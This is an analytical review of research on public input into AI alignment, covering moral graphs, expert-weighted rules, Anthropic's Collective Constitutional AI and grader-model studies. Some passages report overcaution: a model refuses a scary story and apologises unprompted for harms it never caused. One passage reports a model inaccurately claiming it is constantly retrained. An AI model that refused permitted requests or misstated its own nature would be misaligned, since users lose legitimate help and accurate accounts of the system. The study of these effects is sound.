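Klingefjord and colleagues use "alignment target" to mean what developers train a model towards, and they set six criteria for a good one. The table shows their evidence that a moral graph meets each criterion.

| Criterion | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people affected recognise and endorse the values | Survey answers |
| Robust | Outsiders cannot easily manipulate the target | People who began with slogans felt as well represented as others |
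| Fine-grained | The values give clear guidance in a particular situation | A sample conversation between a researcher and GPT-4 using the cards |
| Generalisable | The values apply in new situations | People chose cards written for other questions as often as cards written for their own |
| Scalable | More participants produce wiser values | The rise of "Informed Autonomy" |
| Auditable | People can trace the values to their source and see which ones shaped an answer | Each top-ranked card can be traced back to participants' input |

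The trial tested legitimacy most directly, though only among participants. Its evidence for robustness covers how satisfied people were but not whether anyone could manipulate the result, and the researchers limit their claim to well-meaning participants. The evidence for generalisability is ambiguous. People picked cards from other questions 38.3 per cent of the time and cards from their own question 38.2 per cent. This could mean that the values transfer well, or that the cards are less fine-grained than they look and broad enough to suit almost anything. The trial had no trained model, so it could not show which value had shaped a model's answer.

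### Objectives from the public, rules from experts

Chain of Alignment separates the two parts of a vote by giving them to different people. Konya and colleagues tried it on how chatbots should respond to mental health questions in three domains: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations such as imminent self-harm. They recruited about 600 members of the US public and seven mental health experts to set the objectives for each domain.

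About half of the public participants first discussed the domain online and wrote statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values that should limit how the chatbot pursues them. The researchers estimated the support for each statement in many demographic groups, partly by predicting missing votes, and scored it by its support in the least favourable group:

$$\alpha_j=\min_i a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the share of group $i$ that agrees with statement $j$. Unlike the Polis score, this one doesn't fall just because there are more groups.

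GPT-4 turned the high-scoring statements into objectives, the experts edited them, and the rest of the public participants voted on the edited versions. An objective passed if it had more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in every group. One objective for high-risk situations was that the user avoids impulsive actions.

Each final set of objectives had the support of 96 to 98 per cent of participants, and at least 92 per cent in every group. An earlier process involving some of the same researchers, in which the public voted on a policy for the chatbot's behaviour, had reached 76 per cent. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating wants from predictions increased support. That is plausible, but the comparison was not controlled, and few people would oppose an aim such as helping users understand a diagnosis. The sample was also unrepresentative in some ways. Hispanic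 people made up 6 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the population, and 19 per cent of participants were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52 per cent in a national survey.

The experts then helped write nine to 27 rules for each domain. One rule, for example, forbids the chatbot from promising that a recommendation will improve users' symptoms, to stop them forming a clinically inaccurate picture of mental health. Several experts judged whether each rule would help or hinder each objective. A rule's weight is the share who said it would help minus the share who said it would hinder, averaged over the objectives. The weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65.

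These weights turn the rules into a score for any answer. GPT-4o grades how well the answer follows each rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it, and the total is

$$\text{reward}=\frac{\sum_r w_r\,g_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $w_r$ is the weight of rule $r$ and $g_r$ is the grade. An answer that fully follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2 scores 0.5. Developers could use the score as a reward in training, to block poor answers or to test a model before release.

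Konya and colleagues tested the score only as a measure, on 65 answers that mental health experts had also rated against the objectives. The score had a correlation of 0.84 with the experts' ratings. About 96 per cent of the time, it would rank an answer that the experts thought served the objectives above one that they thought did not. Giving every rule the same weight worked almost as well, with a correlation of 0.83.

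The result shows that the rules reproduce expert judgement fairly accurately, but not that they help people in distress, because nobody measured what happened to users. So the predictions that Konya and colleagues wanted to separate from people's wishes are still the experts' opinions.

One small finding supports their concern about direct votes on rules. Before judging a rule's effects, the experts said whether they personally supported it. Their support correlated weakly and negatively with the rule's usefulness in the scoring test (−0.17 on average), while their judgements about its effects on the objectives correlated weakly and positively (0.23). With so few rules, either correlation could be due to chance.

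### Do the experts regain control?

Letting specialists write the rules has a practical advantage. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a small workshop study of language models as research assistants, non-designers struggled to turn abstract values into features someone could build. But specialists also gain power over what the public's objectives mean in practice. If the public wants deaf children to thrive, audiologists and Deaf signers may write very different rules, both because they predict different results and because they disagree about what thriving is.

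Konya and colleagues use the second public vote to guard against experts or GPT-4 distorting the objectives. The public doesn't vote on the rules, because that would bring back the problem the method is meant to avoid. The experts judged each rule against the objectives, so an outsider could at least check their reasoning. A more varied panel of experts might expose disagreements about what an objective means, though Konya and colleagues did not test this.

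They also suggest that more capable AI models could eventually supplement or replace the experts. In their test, GPT-4 predicted the effects of rules about as well as one expert but less well than a group of experts combined. They argue that the public would keep its influence because it would still set the objectives. But a model could interpret those objectives in its own way, just as an expert can.

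### Has anyone trained a model on a moral graph?

In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues said they were already training a model on a new, larger graph. In *Wise AI*, a funding page, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset, an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper. In his final report there, he says other sources funded the project and gives no results.

The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a model, described in *WiseLLama-8B* (2024). It is a version of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained to mark which values inspired each part of an answer. However, its training data consist of synthetic conversations in which a language model identified what mattered in each situation, so the values did not come from the 500 Americans' graph. The release has no accompanying paper, and the model's description reports no test with users. The institute's project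 list, *Research Applications*, describes training an open model on a large synthetic moral graph as work in progress.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model on a moral graph built from people's own answers. Edelman and colleagues say that structured approaches to values are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They ask whether values collected this way can reliably guide AI agents in ways users would endorse.

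Training could also create problems that interviews can't reveal. A reader commenting on the online announcement *New paper on aligning AI with human values* warned that a model trained hard to produce text that people rate highly on particular values would have an incentive to manipulate those people. The reader thought it safer to ask a model anchored in ordinary human writing to pursue the values mildly, and noted that much would then depend on the model's unstated common sense. Klingefjord and colleagues argue in the paper that linking each value to a context makes a model less likely to push any one value too far, but concede that this could still happen within a single context.

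## Did a model trained on the public's rules behave differently?

In 2023, for the Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic and CIP collected rules from about a thousand Americans, trained a chatbot on them and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own rules. Nobody trained a model on what participants said in STELA, CALMA or the Moral Graph trial. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues say they believe the chatbot trained on the public's rules was the first language model trained on principles that the public had supplied collectively. Anthropic's October 2023 announcement, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, is franker than the paper about what went wrong.

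### A thousand Americans and 21 examples

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and tried to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match it on race because the company's tools did not allow it. They also considered recruiting through social media adverts or groups such as Black in AI, but decided a national sample was a manageable first step.

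A screening test admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without the test, many people sent in confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the test would not distort the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But many people who have heard of a product never read about it or discuss it, so the sample represented, at best, Americans who were following the subject.

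Participants used a modified version of Polis that required them to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. They could not discuss the statements with one another, as is usual in Polis, and the researchers did not show them examples of a chatbot's answers. Huang and colleagues later listed both as things to improve.

To start the voting, the researchers wrote 21 statements themselves, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Nine of the 21 are still recognisable in the finished constitution, often almost word for word, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. One is the principle about respecting human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, which participants voted for but the researchers wrote. Anthropic gives it as an example of the public agreeing with the company. The researchers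 think their statements made little difference to the outcome, because later voters had hundreds of others to choose from, but the number that survived suggests they had more influence than that.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

CIP moderated the statements on its own, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements. Some cases were easy, such as a request that the chatbot use the latest database. Others were closer to a value judgement, such as the decision to remove a statement that people with a criminal record should not have access to AI. Anthropic concedes that reasonable people could disagree with these decisions.

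Polis found two opinion groups. The published chart gives them 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094 rather than 1,002, apparently because it includes people whom the researchers later excluded as invalid. The researchers ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus, the Polis score that multiplies together each group's level of agreement. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

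The researchers had no obvious cut-off for the public's statements. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they worked down the ranking until they had 95 from the public too. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable, and they did not know whether their training method would work with one of a very different length. This put the cut-off at 0.723. With two groups, a statement could reach it with about 85 per cent support in both, or with 95 per cent in one and 76 per cent in the other.

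A statement with the median score narrowly missed the cut-off, so some fairly popular ideas were left out. Other rejected statements had little support, such as the suggestion that AI should be an ordained minister. Two failed because the groups disagreed about them. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had also written both of these.

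Huang and colleagues conclude that people largely agree about how chatbots should behave. They measured division with a polarisation index:

$$PI = 1 - \left|\frac{n_{\text{agree}}}{n_{\text{total}}} - \frac{n_{\text{disagree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\right|$$

The index is 1 when voters split evenly on a statement, and 0.3 when 80 per cent agree and 10 per cent disagree. The median was 0.25, which is low. But as with CIP's community chatbots, vague principles are easy to support, and the researchers acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

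Three people then separately merged statements with the same meaning and settled their differences. For example, they combined three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one. Merging stopped an idea from gaining influence just because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. It also discarded a sign of what people cared about most, and Anthropic is unsure whether this was the right choice. The company's own constitution, by contrast, repeats itself, using the word "harmless" six times.

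Finally, the researchers turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two answers, because Constitutional AI needs its principles in that form. One participant had written "Never sexually harass". The statement changed twice on its way into the constitution:

- **After moderation:** The AI should never sexually harass users.
- **In the constitution:** Choose the response that is least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users.

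The participant wanted a ban, but under the principle the model chooses the better of two answers, even if both are bad, and now judges them by how users would see them. The researchers tried to change as little as possible, and most of the other rewrites are closer to the original. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The researchers did not ask the participants to approve the final list of 75 principles, and an average participant had voted on no more than about an eighth of the 275 statements it came from.

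### How the two constitutions differ

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public's 75 principles alongside the company's 58. To compare them, the researchers gave each principle a label of one or two words, such as "objectivity", and looked for matches. They estimated the overlap at roughly 50 per cent. Some matches were a matter of opinion, and the researchers hesitated over the sexual harassment principle before deciding that it matched a company principle against harassing answers in general.

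The public's constitution focuses more on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than the company's does. Over half of its principles describe good behaviour to encourage, while the company's more often describe bad behaviour to avoid. Only the company's constitution includes principles about not sounding like a medical authority and preferring answers suitable for children.

When parents ask whether their deaf baby is disabled, the public's constitution points towards explaining both the medical and the linguistic view, because it favours balanced information that reflects all sides. It also favours answers that are understanding towards "people with disabilities", a label that many Deaf people reject. Members of the general public can ask for accessibility without knowing how the people it is meant to help describe themselves.

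### Two models with one difference

The researchers trained two models the same size as Claude Instant, Anthropic's small, fast model at the time. One used the public's constitution and the other used the company's (the "standard constitution" in the paper). Everything else was the same, including the text the models had learned from, the human ratings of helpfulness, the prompts, the number of training steps and the random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training). Any difference in behaviour should therefore come from the constitution.

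As in the original version of Constitutional AI, the constitutions affected only the training meant to make the models harmless. The prompts for that training came from Anthropic's existing collection of harmful requests. Those prompts suit principles about violence or scams, but they give a model little practice at being creative or adapting to a disabled user. Anthropic says using the same prompts for both models was "likely a mistake" that it noticed too late. This probably made the two models more alike.

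In the first attempts, the model might also respond to "hey" by apologizing for harmful replies it had never given. The training had rewarded harmlessness too heavily, so the researchers reduced its weight until people found the balance acceptable. They adjusted both models, so the comparison is still fair, but the change shows how much a chatbot's manner depends on settings that aren't in any constitution. Anthropic adds that the team might not have managed the training without working closely with the people who invented the method.

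### What the tests found

| Test | Public's model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: questions on many academic subjects | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two models were equally capable, so the public's rules did no measurable damage to knowledge or reasoning. For the last two rows, paid raters in the United States chatted with two models at once and picked the reply they preferred, 500 times for each pair of models. The researchers turned the results into Elo scores, which come from chess. If one model scores $d$ points higher than another, the chance that a rater prefers it is, on the usual scale,

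$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The two-point gap in helpfulness is not statistically significant. The 22-point gap in harmlessness is barely significant, and it means raters would choose the standard model about 53 times in 100.

The paper is inconsistent about what this last score measures. In the table it is labelled "harmfulness", which would mean that the standard model, with the higher score, did worse than the public's model. In the text it is labelled harmlessness, but the stated conclusion is that people found the standard model slightly more *helpful*. Most likely, the score measures harmlessness and the standard model did slightly better.

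The summaries omit that small disadvantage. Anthropic's announcement reported no significant difference. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a memo for policymakers, described the models as equally helpful and harmless, and CIP also reported equivalent performance and called the project a success. Those accounts appeared before the paper, but the paper's abstract also reports equivalent performance. A preference of 53 to 47 may not matter much in practice, though it is one of the few differences the tests found.

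The clearest result in favour of the public's model came from BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question. For example, a model might read that a deaf applicant and a hearing applicant both had interviews, then be asked which one was unprepared. The unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The public's model had lower bias scores than the standard model on all nine of the test's social dimensions, and lower scores than Claude Instant 1.2 on six. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small.

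The biggest improvements were for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the accessibility principle explains the improvement for disability. That may be right, but no principle mentions physical appearance. Under the public's constitution, the model should also ask for clarification when unsure and avoid giving information without high confidence. A model that had learned to guess less often would improve on all nine dimensions. The published scores are compatible with both explanations.

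### Why the public's model sounded less like the public

The researchers also tested both models on OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to national opinion survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. For every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, the public's model was two to three percentage points less representative than the standard model. Both models' answers were somewhat closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives.

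Huang and colleagues think the model trained on the public's rules was less like the public because it more often declined to answer, usually explaining that it preferred not to give subjective opinions. People answering a survey rarely do that. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their opinions, so a lower score may even be a sign that the rules worked. Developers who want to reflect the public's values need to decide whether they mean impartiality or shared opinions.

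On questions with a factual answer, the public's model was more forthcoming. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it said no and explained that the evidence for six Apollo landings was overwhelming. The standard model replied that it had no view on such controversial claims. The public's model also set out the scientific consensus on climate change, although it first said that it did not judge whether climate change was real.

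Other differences were mostly in tone. In response to an angry complaint about somebody with twenty items in the express checkout line, the public's model suggested giving the shopper the benefit of the doubt, while the standard model apologised and said that negative judgements about other people's shopping were not constructive. The public's model was friendlier, but neither joined in the complaint. When the researchers asked about banning dogfights, the public's model condemned dogfighting outright, while the standard model steered away from the subject.

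Sometimes a principle had an effect its supporters may not have intended. One of the 75 principles is that the model should choose the least scary answer. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the standard model began one about a woman alone in a house at night. Whoever proposed the principle may only have wanted a chatbot that wasn't frightening to talk to.

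Another principle favours answers that indicate learning from mistakes and improvement. When the researchers asked the public's model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and claimed that its creators were constantly training it on new data. The standard model replied that it did not learn from new experiences, which is more accurate for a chatbot whose training has finished. The public's constitution repeatedly calls for truthfulness, but it has no rule for resolving conflicts between principles. Huang and colleagues left that to the model and regard it as a gap that needs more human input.

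These examples show what the models could do, but not how often they did it. Two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts to bring out the differences, and the paper includes no count of the replies. One example is also weaker than it looks. The researchers asked each model whether it agreed with the principle about not giving information without high confidence, and they treat the public's model as agreeing. Its reply begins by agreeing but goes on to object that "withholding or qualifying information simply due to lower confidence could limit transparency".

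### Was it the public's values that made the difference?

The experiment gives good evidence that changing the text of a constitution can change a model's behaviour, but it is less clear which changes to the text mattered. The public's constitution differed from the company's in content, length, repetition and how often it used positive wording. To separate these effects, the researchers could have trained a third model on the company's values rewritten in the public's style.

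They also compared only one finished model for each constitution. Using the same random seeds removes one accidental difference between the two models, but it doesn't show how much the scores would change with other seeds or with a few principles reworded. A few more runs of each would have shown whether a small gap, such as the one in harmlessness, was larger than the usual variation. The bias result is less likely to be an accident because the difference is in the same direction on all nine dimensions, although the nine may well be correlated.

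More importantly, Huang and colleagues had no measure of whether either model followed its constitution, as they repeatedly acknowledge. BBQ and the mathematics test existed long before the participants voted, and neither was designed around what they asked for. For example, none of the tests measured whether the model was more accessible to disabled users, which was one of the public's distinctive requests.

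The researchers also didn't ask the participants what they thought of the model. A separate group of paid workers compared the models, judging general helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers could fairly easily have shown some of the original 1,002 people pairs of answers, without saying which model had written them, and asked which was closer to what they had wanted. The memo tells policymakers that public input can make "meaningful and positive differences" to a model's behaviour. The lower bias scores partly support that, but they don't show that the people who voted would recognise their wishes in the result.

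Later work gives a reason to doubt that the model followed all 75 principles equally well. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of principles work in Constitutional AI. Their material included the 20 most popular and 20 least popular statements from the public's vote, but not the finished public constitution, because researchers had modified the participants' words. A language model choosing between two answers matched human choices better when it used positively worded principles, such as "choose the response that is most reliable", than when it used negatively worded ones, such as "least unreliable".

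After training, the pattern reversed. Models followed negative principles well but struggled with positive ones. The public's principles differ from the company's in being mostly positive, so a model trained on them may have struggled to follow the ones that set them apart. The evidence is indirect, because Kyrychenko and colleagues trained their own models for a case study on safety and did not test Anthropic's. They also found that 15 principles chosen from a constitution of 58 were enough to keep strong safety scores, which makes it doubtful that the public's constitution needed 95 ideas to train a model well.

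### Replications and critiques

No published study appears to have repeated the whole experiment, from the public vote to a comparison of trained models. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) comes closest, but it covers only the training. Zhang applied Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Hostile prompts succeeded 40.8 per cent less often, but helpfulness scores fell by 9.8 per cent. The final model also showed signs of collapse, where a model trained on its own output starts to deteriorate. Zhang suggests that small models may not write well enough to learn from their own output. This matters for communities that want to train a model on their own rules, because small open models are the ones they can most easily afford.

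*Thomson* (2026) describes a more recent attempt to build a model on public rules. Its developers wanted a sovereign model, meaning one that a country or public body can govern for itself. They rejected commercial companies' constitutions and used one from the Public AI constitutional project, which is open to public contributions and debate. They call the model's alignment with that constitution "an aspiration rather than a solved problem", so it is still unclear how well the model follows its rules, a question Huang and colleagues also left open in 2024.

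Critics mostly accept the experiment's results but dispute their implications. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that an overlap of 50 per cent is also a divergence of 50 per cent. He takes the experiment as proof that public input is feasible and leads to different and in some respects better results, and he criticises Anthropic for publishing a new constitution in January 2026 that does not mention the experiment. The 50 per cent figure is weak evidence of either similarity or difference, because it comes from matching short labels by hand, and some of the matches began as statements the researchers had borrowed from the company's constitution. The claim that the results were better rests mainly on the bias test.

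*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that the method is a kind of majority rule, because principles chosen by most participants also govern those who disagreed. This is only partly fair, since a statement needed at least about 72 per cent support in both opinion groups to pass. But this threshold protected only minorities large enough to form an opinion group, and Deaf participants were probably too few to do so.

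*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) criticises how disagreement is handled, and proposes marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would keep the minority's wording beside the majority's, with a record of who supported each and why. The two rejected statements about individual liberty and the common good might qualify as contested, but only if the disagreement persisted after an informed discussion, which the participants in 2023 never had.

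Beltoft and colleagues tested their process only in a simulation, in which 1,000 artificial citizens proposed rules to a committee of 50. The process resisted harmful rules until more than 55 per cent of citizens were trying to get them adopted. However, half the committee seats belonged to developers, whom the simulation assumed to be honest. When developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer and at least three-quarters of citizens were pushing for harmful rules, typically nearly all the adopted rules were harmful. The safeguard therefore depends on trusting the developers, and Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that giving developers more seats takes power away from citizens.

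Beltoft and colleagues have not trained a model on such a constitution either. A model could respond to a contested provision by presenting every reasonable position, by following the majority's wording unless a particular deployment calls for the minority's, or by referring the question to a person. They would leave that choice to whoever trains or deploys the model.

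## How can anyone tell whether a system follows a community's norms?

Anthropic trained one chatbot on the public's constitution and another on its own. The first had lower bias scores, but nobody measured whether either chatbot followed its constitution. Evidence about participation can show four different things, none of which guarantees the next: that a community's rules differ from the developer's, that the system's outputs differ, that the outputs follow the rules, or that the community judges the outputs better.

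Under one STELA rule, a chatbot should not assume anything about the user, such as their identity, unless the user has stated it. Suppose a developer adds this rule to a chatbot's instructions, and a user writes that their baby has failed a hearing test and asks what happens next.

Reading the two rulesets is enough to tell whether the rules differ. If the developer's list doesn't mention assumptions, the community's rule against making them is new, though the chatbot may already have been avoiding them.

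The developer asks the same question with and without the rule and compares the outputs. Without the rule, the chatbot might begin, "As hearing parents, you must be shocked." With it, that sentence might disappear. But the answer might also keep the assumption and only become longer or more hesitant, which would still count as a difference.

To test whether a system follows a rule against assuming things the user has not said, a grader, either a person or a model, reads each answer and marks whether it makes such an assumption. The pass rate alone can overstate the rule's effect. If 85 answers in 100 passed before the developer added the rule and 90 pass afterward, the rule accounts for only about five.

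The community may still dislike how a system behaves when it follows the rule. A chatbot could obey the rule perfectly by first asking about the parents' hearing, language and religion, but tired parents might prefer that it make a sensible guess.

### Test questions and graders

An adherence test needs questions that could lead the model to break the rule. A request to convert miles into kilometres, for example, would hardly test a rule against making assumptions. *SpecEval* (2025) automates the process for developers' published rulesets. One model writes test prompts for each statement in a ruleset, the model under test answers them, and a grader model judges whether each answer adheres to the statement. The score is the share of answers judged to adhere. *Reflect* (2026) instead uses GPT-4.1 to score every answer against every principle from 1 (complete violation) to 5 (complete conformity),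 and counts a score of 1 or 2 as breaking the principle.

Researchers usually check such graders against people. Raw agreement can mislead, because if 90 per cent of answers obey a rule, a grader that approves everything will be right 90 per cent of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader approves. The careless grader scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each judged whether 30 answers broke a particular rule. They agreed with the grader model 86.7 per cent of the time, which gave a kappa of 0.71.

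People also disagree with one another. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated how strongly 100 answers endorsed or rejected a position, on a five-point scale. They gave the same rating 56 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 matched one of them 80 per cent of the time and the other 62 per cent. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), 162 paid annotators compared alternative answers with those from a model trained to follow principles. The majority preferred the trained model's answer in 85.3 per cent of comparisons, and the grader model chose it in 91.3 per cent. These checks show that a grader can come close to what students or paid annotators think a rule means, but none of those people belonged to a community that had written the rule.

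The results were much worse when the human graders were closer to the intended users. Hamna and colleagues interviewed five Indian health organisations about what makes a good chatbot answer and drew up four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam wrote 810 health questions, and 23 paid workers graded the answers of three models. Two grader models applied the same criteria, and their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the workers'.

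The grader models gave nearly everything top marks, while the workers noticed moderate differences in quality. In direct comparisons, the workers preferred Alibaba's Qwen3 overall, but GPT-4o's judgments favoured the Indian model Sarvam-M. The correlation of 0.13 may exaggerate the disagreement, because bunched scores vary little and individual ratings are noisy. But *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the grading of legal reasoning, and warns against replacing human graders with models just because the models agree with each other.

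### Rules people like and rules models follow

C3AI tested whether principles led a model to the answers people preferred, and whether a trained model followed them. Kyrychenko and colleagues began with 495 rules and values from AI research and psychology, cut them to 185 and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers. They then took 1,800 conversations in which people had already picked the better answer and had Llama 3-8B choose again under each principle, for a total of 333,000 choices.

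The model's choices matched people's 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Wording a principle positively rather than negatively multiplied the odds of a match by 1.27. The paper describes this as a match being 27 per cent more likely, but odds are not probabilities. If negatively worded principles matched people's choices 55 per cent of the time, positively worded ones would match about 61 per cent of the time.

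Next, the researchers trained one model on the 58 principles in Anthropic's constitution and another on 15 of them. Both models and the baseline they started from answered 300 questions from a collection designed to test harmlessness. A separate copy of Llama 3-8B chose between each trained model's answer and the baseline's according to each of the 58 principles. On average across the principles, the trained models won 45.5 and 45.9 per cent of the comparisons. By this measure, training on the constitution made the models slightly worse at following it.

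Win rates vary widely between principles. Of the ten principles with the highest win rates, eight have negative wording, and of the ten with the lowest, eight have positive wording. This is the basis for the finding that trained models follow negative principles better. However, both models had their lowest win rate on a negative principle about ethical sensitivity (23 per cent for the model trained on 58 principles and 21 per cent for the other). Subject matter could also explain the difference, because most of the high-scoring principles require caution or cultural sensitivity, while many of the low-scoring ones concern broad ideals such as human rights. Training models on the same principle in both wordings would separate the two explanations.

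For some principles, the two tests gave opposite results. Choosing answers by a principle of caution about medical advice matched people's choices 51.3 per cent of the time, yet the model trained on all 58 principles beat the baseline on that principle in 62 per cent of comparisons. Choosing answers by respect for human rights matched people's choices 61.6 per cent of the time in conversations about avoiding harm, but the same model won only 34 per cent of comparisons on that principle.

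A high score on a rule may have little to do with the rule itself. On "Minimal Assumptions", a principle that resembles the STELA rule, the model trained on the full constitution beat the baseline 60 per cent of the time. The model trained on 15 principles, which did not include "Minimal Assumptions", beat the baseline 64 per cent of the time.

All these win rates depend on the judgement of one small model, and Kyrychenko and colleagues acknowledge that a different grader might give different results. The grader also had to choose one answer even if both obeyed the principle or both broke it, so a win rate does not measure how often a model complied.

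### When communities help write the criteria

Communities can help decide what a grader should look for. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The researchers wanted a rubric (a list of marking criteria) for each of six objects they had chosen: a guide cane and a braille notetaker (a device for reading and writing braille), the Pallanguzhi board game and Mridangam drum from Tamil Nadu, and the Kasavu saree and Chundan Vallam racing boat from Kerala.

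In hour-long online workshops, participants considered AI-generated images and real photographs of the objects. Blind participants heard descriptions and could bring a sighted partner. Everyone said whether each image was fit to represent the object to the public, explained why, and then named the features that mattered most. The researchers turned these remarks into 48 yes-or-no criteria. An image counted as "culturally appropriate" only if it met every criterion for its object.

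Participants knew details about the objects that GPT-4o left out when the researchers asked it to write rubrics. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. The community's rubric ruled out screens and required braille dots in a valid arrangement that a finger could read. GPT-4o's rubric for the Mridangam omitted the black circular membrane on the drumheads, which is essential to the drum's tone. Its rubric for the saree was much closer to the community's.

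The researchers decided what went into the rubrics and dropped features that participants disagreed about, such as red tape on a guide cane, which often indicates that the user is deafblind. They could also leave out a preference that participants shared. Blind participants consistently preferred pictures of notetakers with braille keyboards, but the finished rubric also accepts an ordinary keyboard.

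To check the rubrics, researchers applied them to the workshop images and matched the majority's verdict on more than 80 per cent. This is weak support for the rubrics, because the researchers had written them from discussions of those same images. All 16 Mridangam images failed under their rubric, including the two that most participants accepted, yet the verdicts still matched the majority's on 14.

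The researchers then used five image generators to make 50 new images of each object. For each object, the researcher who had run its workshops graded the images using the rubric, and GPT-4o did the same. The last column of the table shows how often a grader that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher.

| Object | Researcher approved | GPT-4o approved | Agreement | Agreement if rejecting everything |
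|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 78 to 88 per cent of images, but a grader that rejected every image would have done at least as well for every object except the guide cane. The published rates imply a kappa of about 0.67 for the cane and 0.14 for Pallanguzhi, where GPT-4o accepted only 22 per cent of the images that the researcher had approved. For the other objects, it erred mainly by accepting images that the researcher had rejected.

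GPT-4o could reliably tell whether a cane was white, agreeing with the researcher 98 per cent of the time. It did badly on shapes, arrangements and materials. The two agreed on whether braille was valid 39 per cent of the time. The researcher accepted the braille in a tenth of the images, while GPT-4o accepted it in two-thirds. It misjudged several criteria that participants considered especially important. Johnson and colleagues did not try to improve the grader, so a newer model or clearer criteria might do better.

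### Does a grader share the community's reading of a rule?

Some of the difficulty lay in the written criteria. Johnson and colleagues also had a second researcher, who had not worked with the participants, apply the rubrics. The two researchers agreed on at least 88 per cent of the images for each of five objects, but on only 64 per cent for the guide cane. One criterion says that a Kasavu saree must not have "heavy embellishments". The researcher who had run the workshops knew that participants accepted a decorated border, while the second researcher took the phrase to forbid all embellishment. A model given only the rubric also lacks the first researcher's knowledge of what participants accepted.

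Even this comparison used labels from researchers, some of whom belonged to the communities. The workshop participants did not label the new images, so the study could not show whether GPT-4o applied the criteria as they would have.

Online communities allow a larger test because they have written rules and moderators who apply them every day. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderator decisions in 24 Reddit communities. They gave six language models a community's description, its rules and a comment, and asked whether the comment should stay. Moderators had removed the comment in half of the 24,000 test cases.

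The best model had a macro-F1 score of 0.61 on comments where human moderators had not disagreed, and about 0.51 where they had. Macro-F1 gives approvals and removals equal weight, and coin tosses would score about 0.5 on a set like this one. The models saw only the comment, though, and moderators sometimes remove a whole discussion for reasons that aren't apparent from any single comment. Moderators' final decisions are also an imperfect record of a community's norms, since the disputed comments often involved users' complaints about moderators.

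Earlier evidence points the same way. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that models enforcing Reddit rules struggled with community-specific rules that went beyond general ones about incivility and hate speech. In *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), language models that are now old detected breaches of Wikipedia's neutrality policy with 64 per cent accuracy. When the models rewrote biased passages, crowdworkers rated 70 per cent of the rewrites more neutral than Wikipedia editors' versions. But the models also made many changes that the editors had not considered necessary. A developer who asked only the crowdworkers would have concluded that the models applied the policy better than the community did.

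### Taking the system back to the participants

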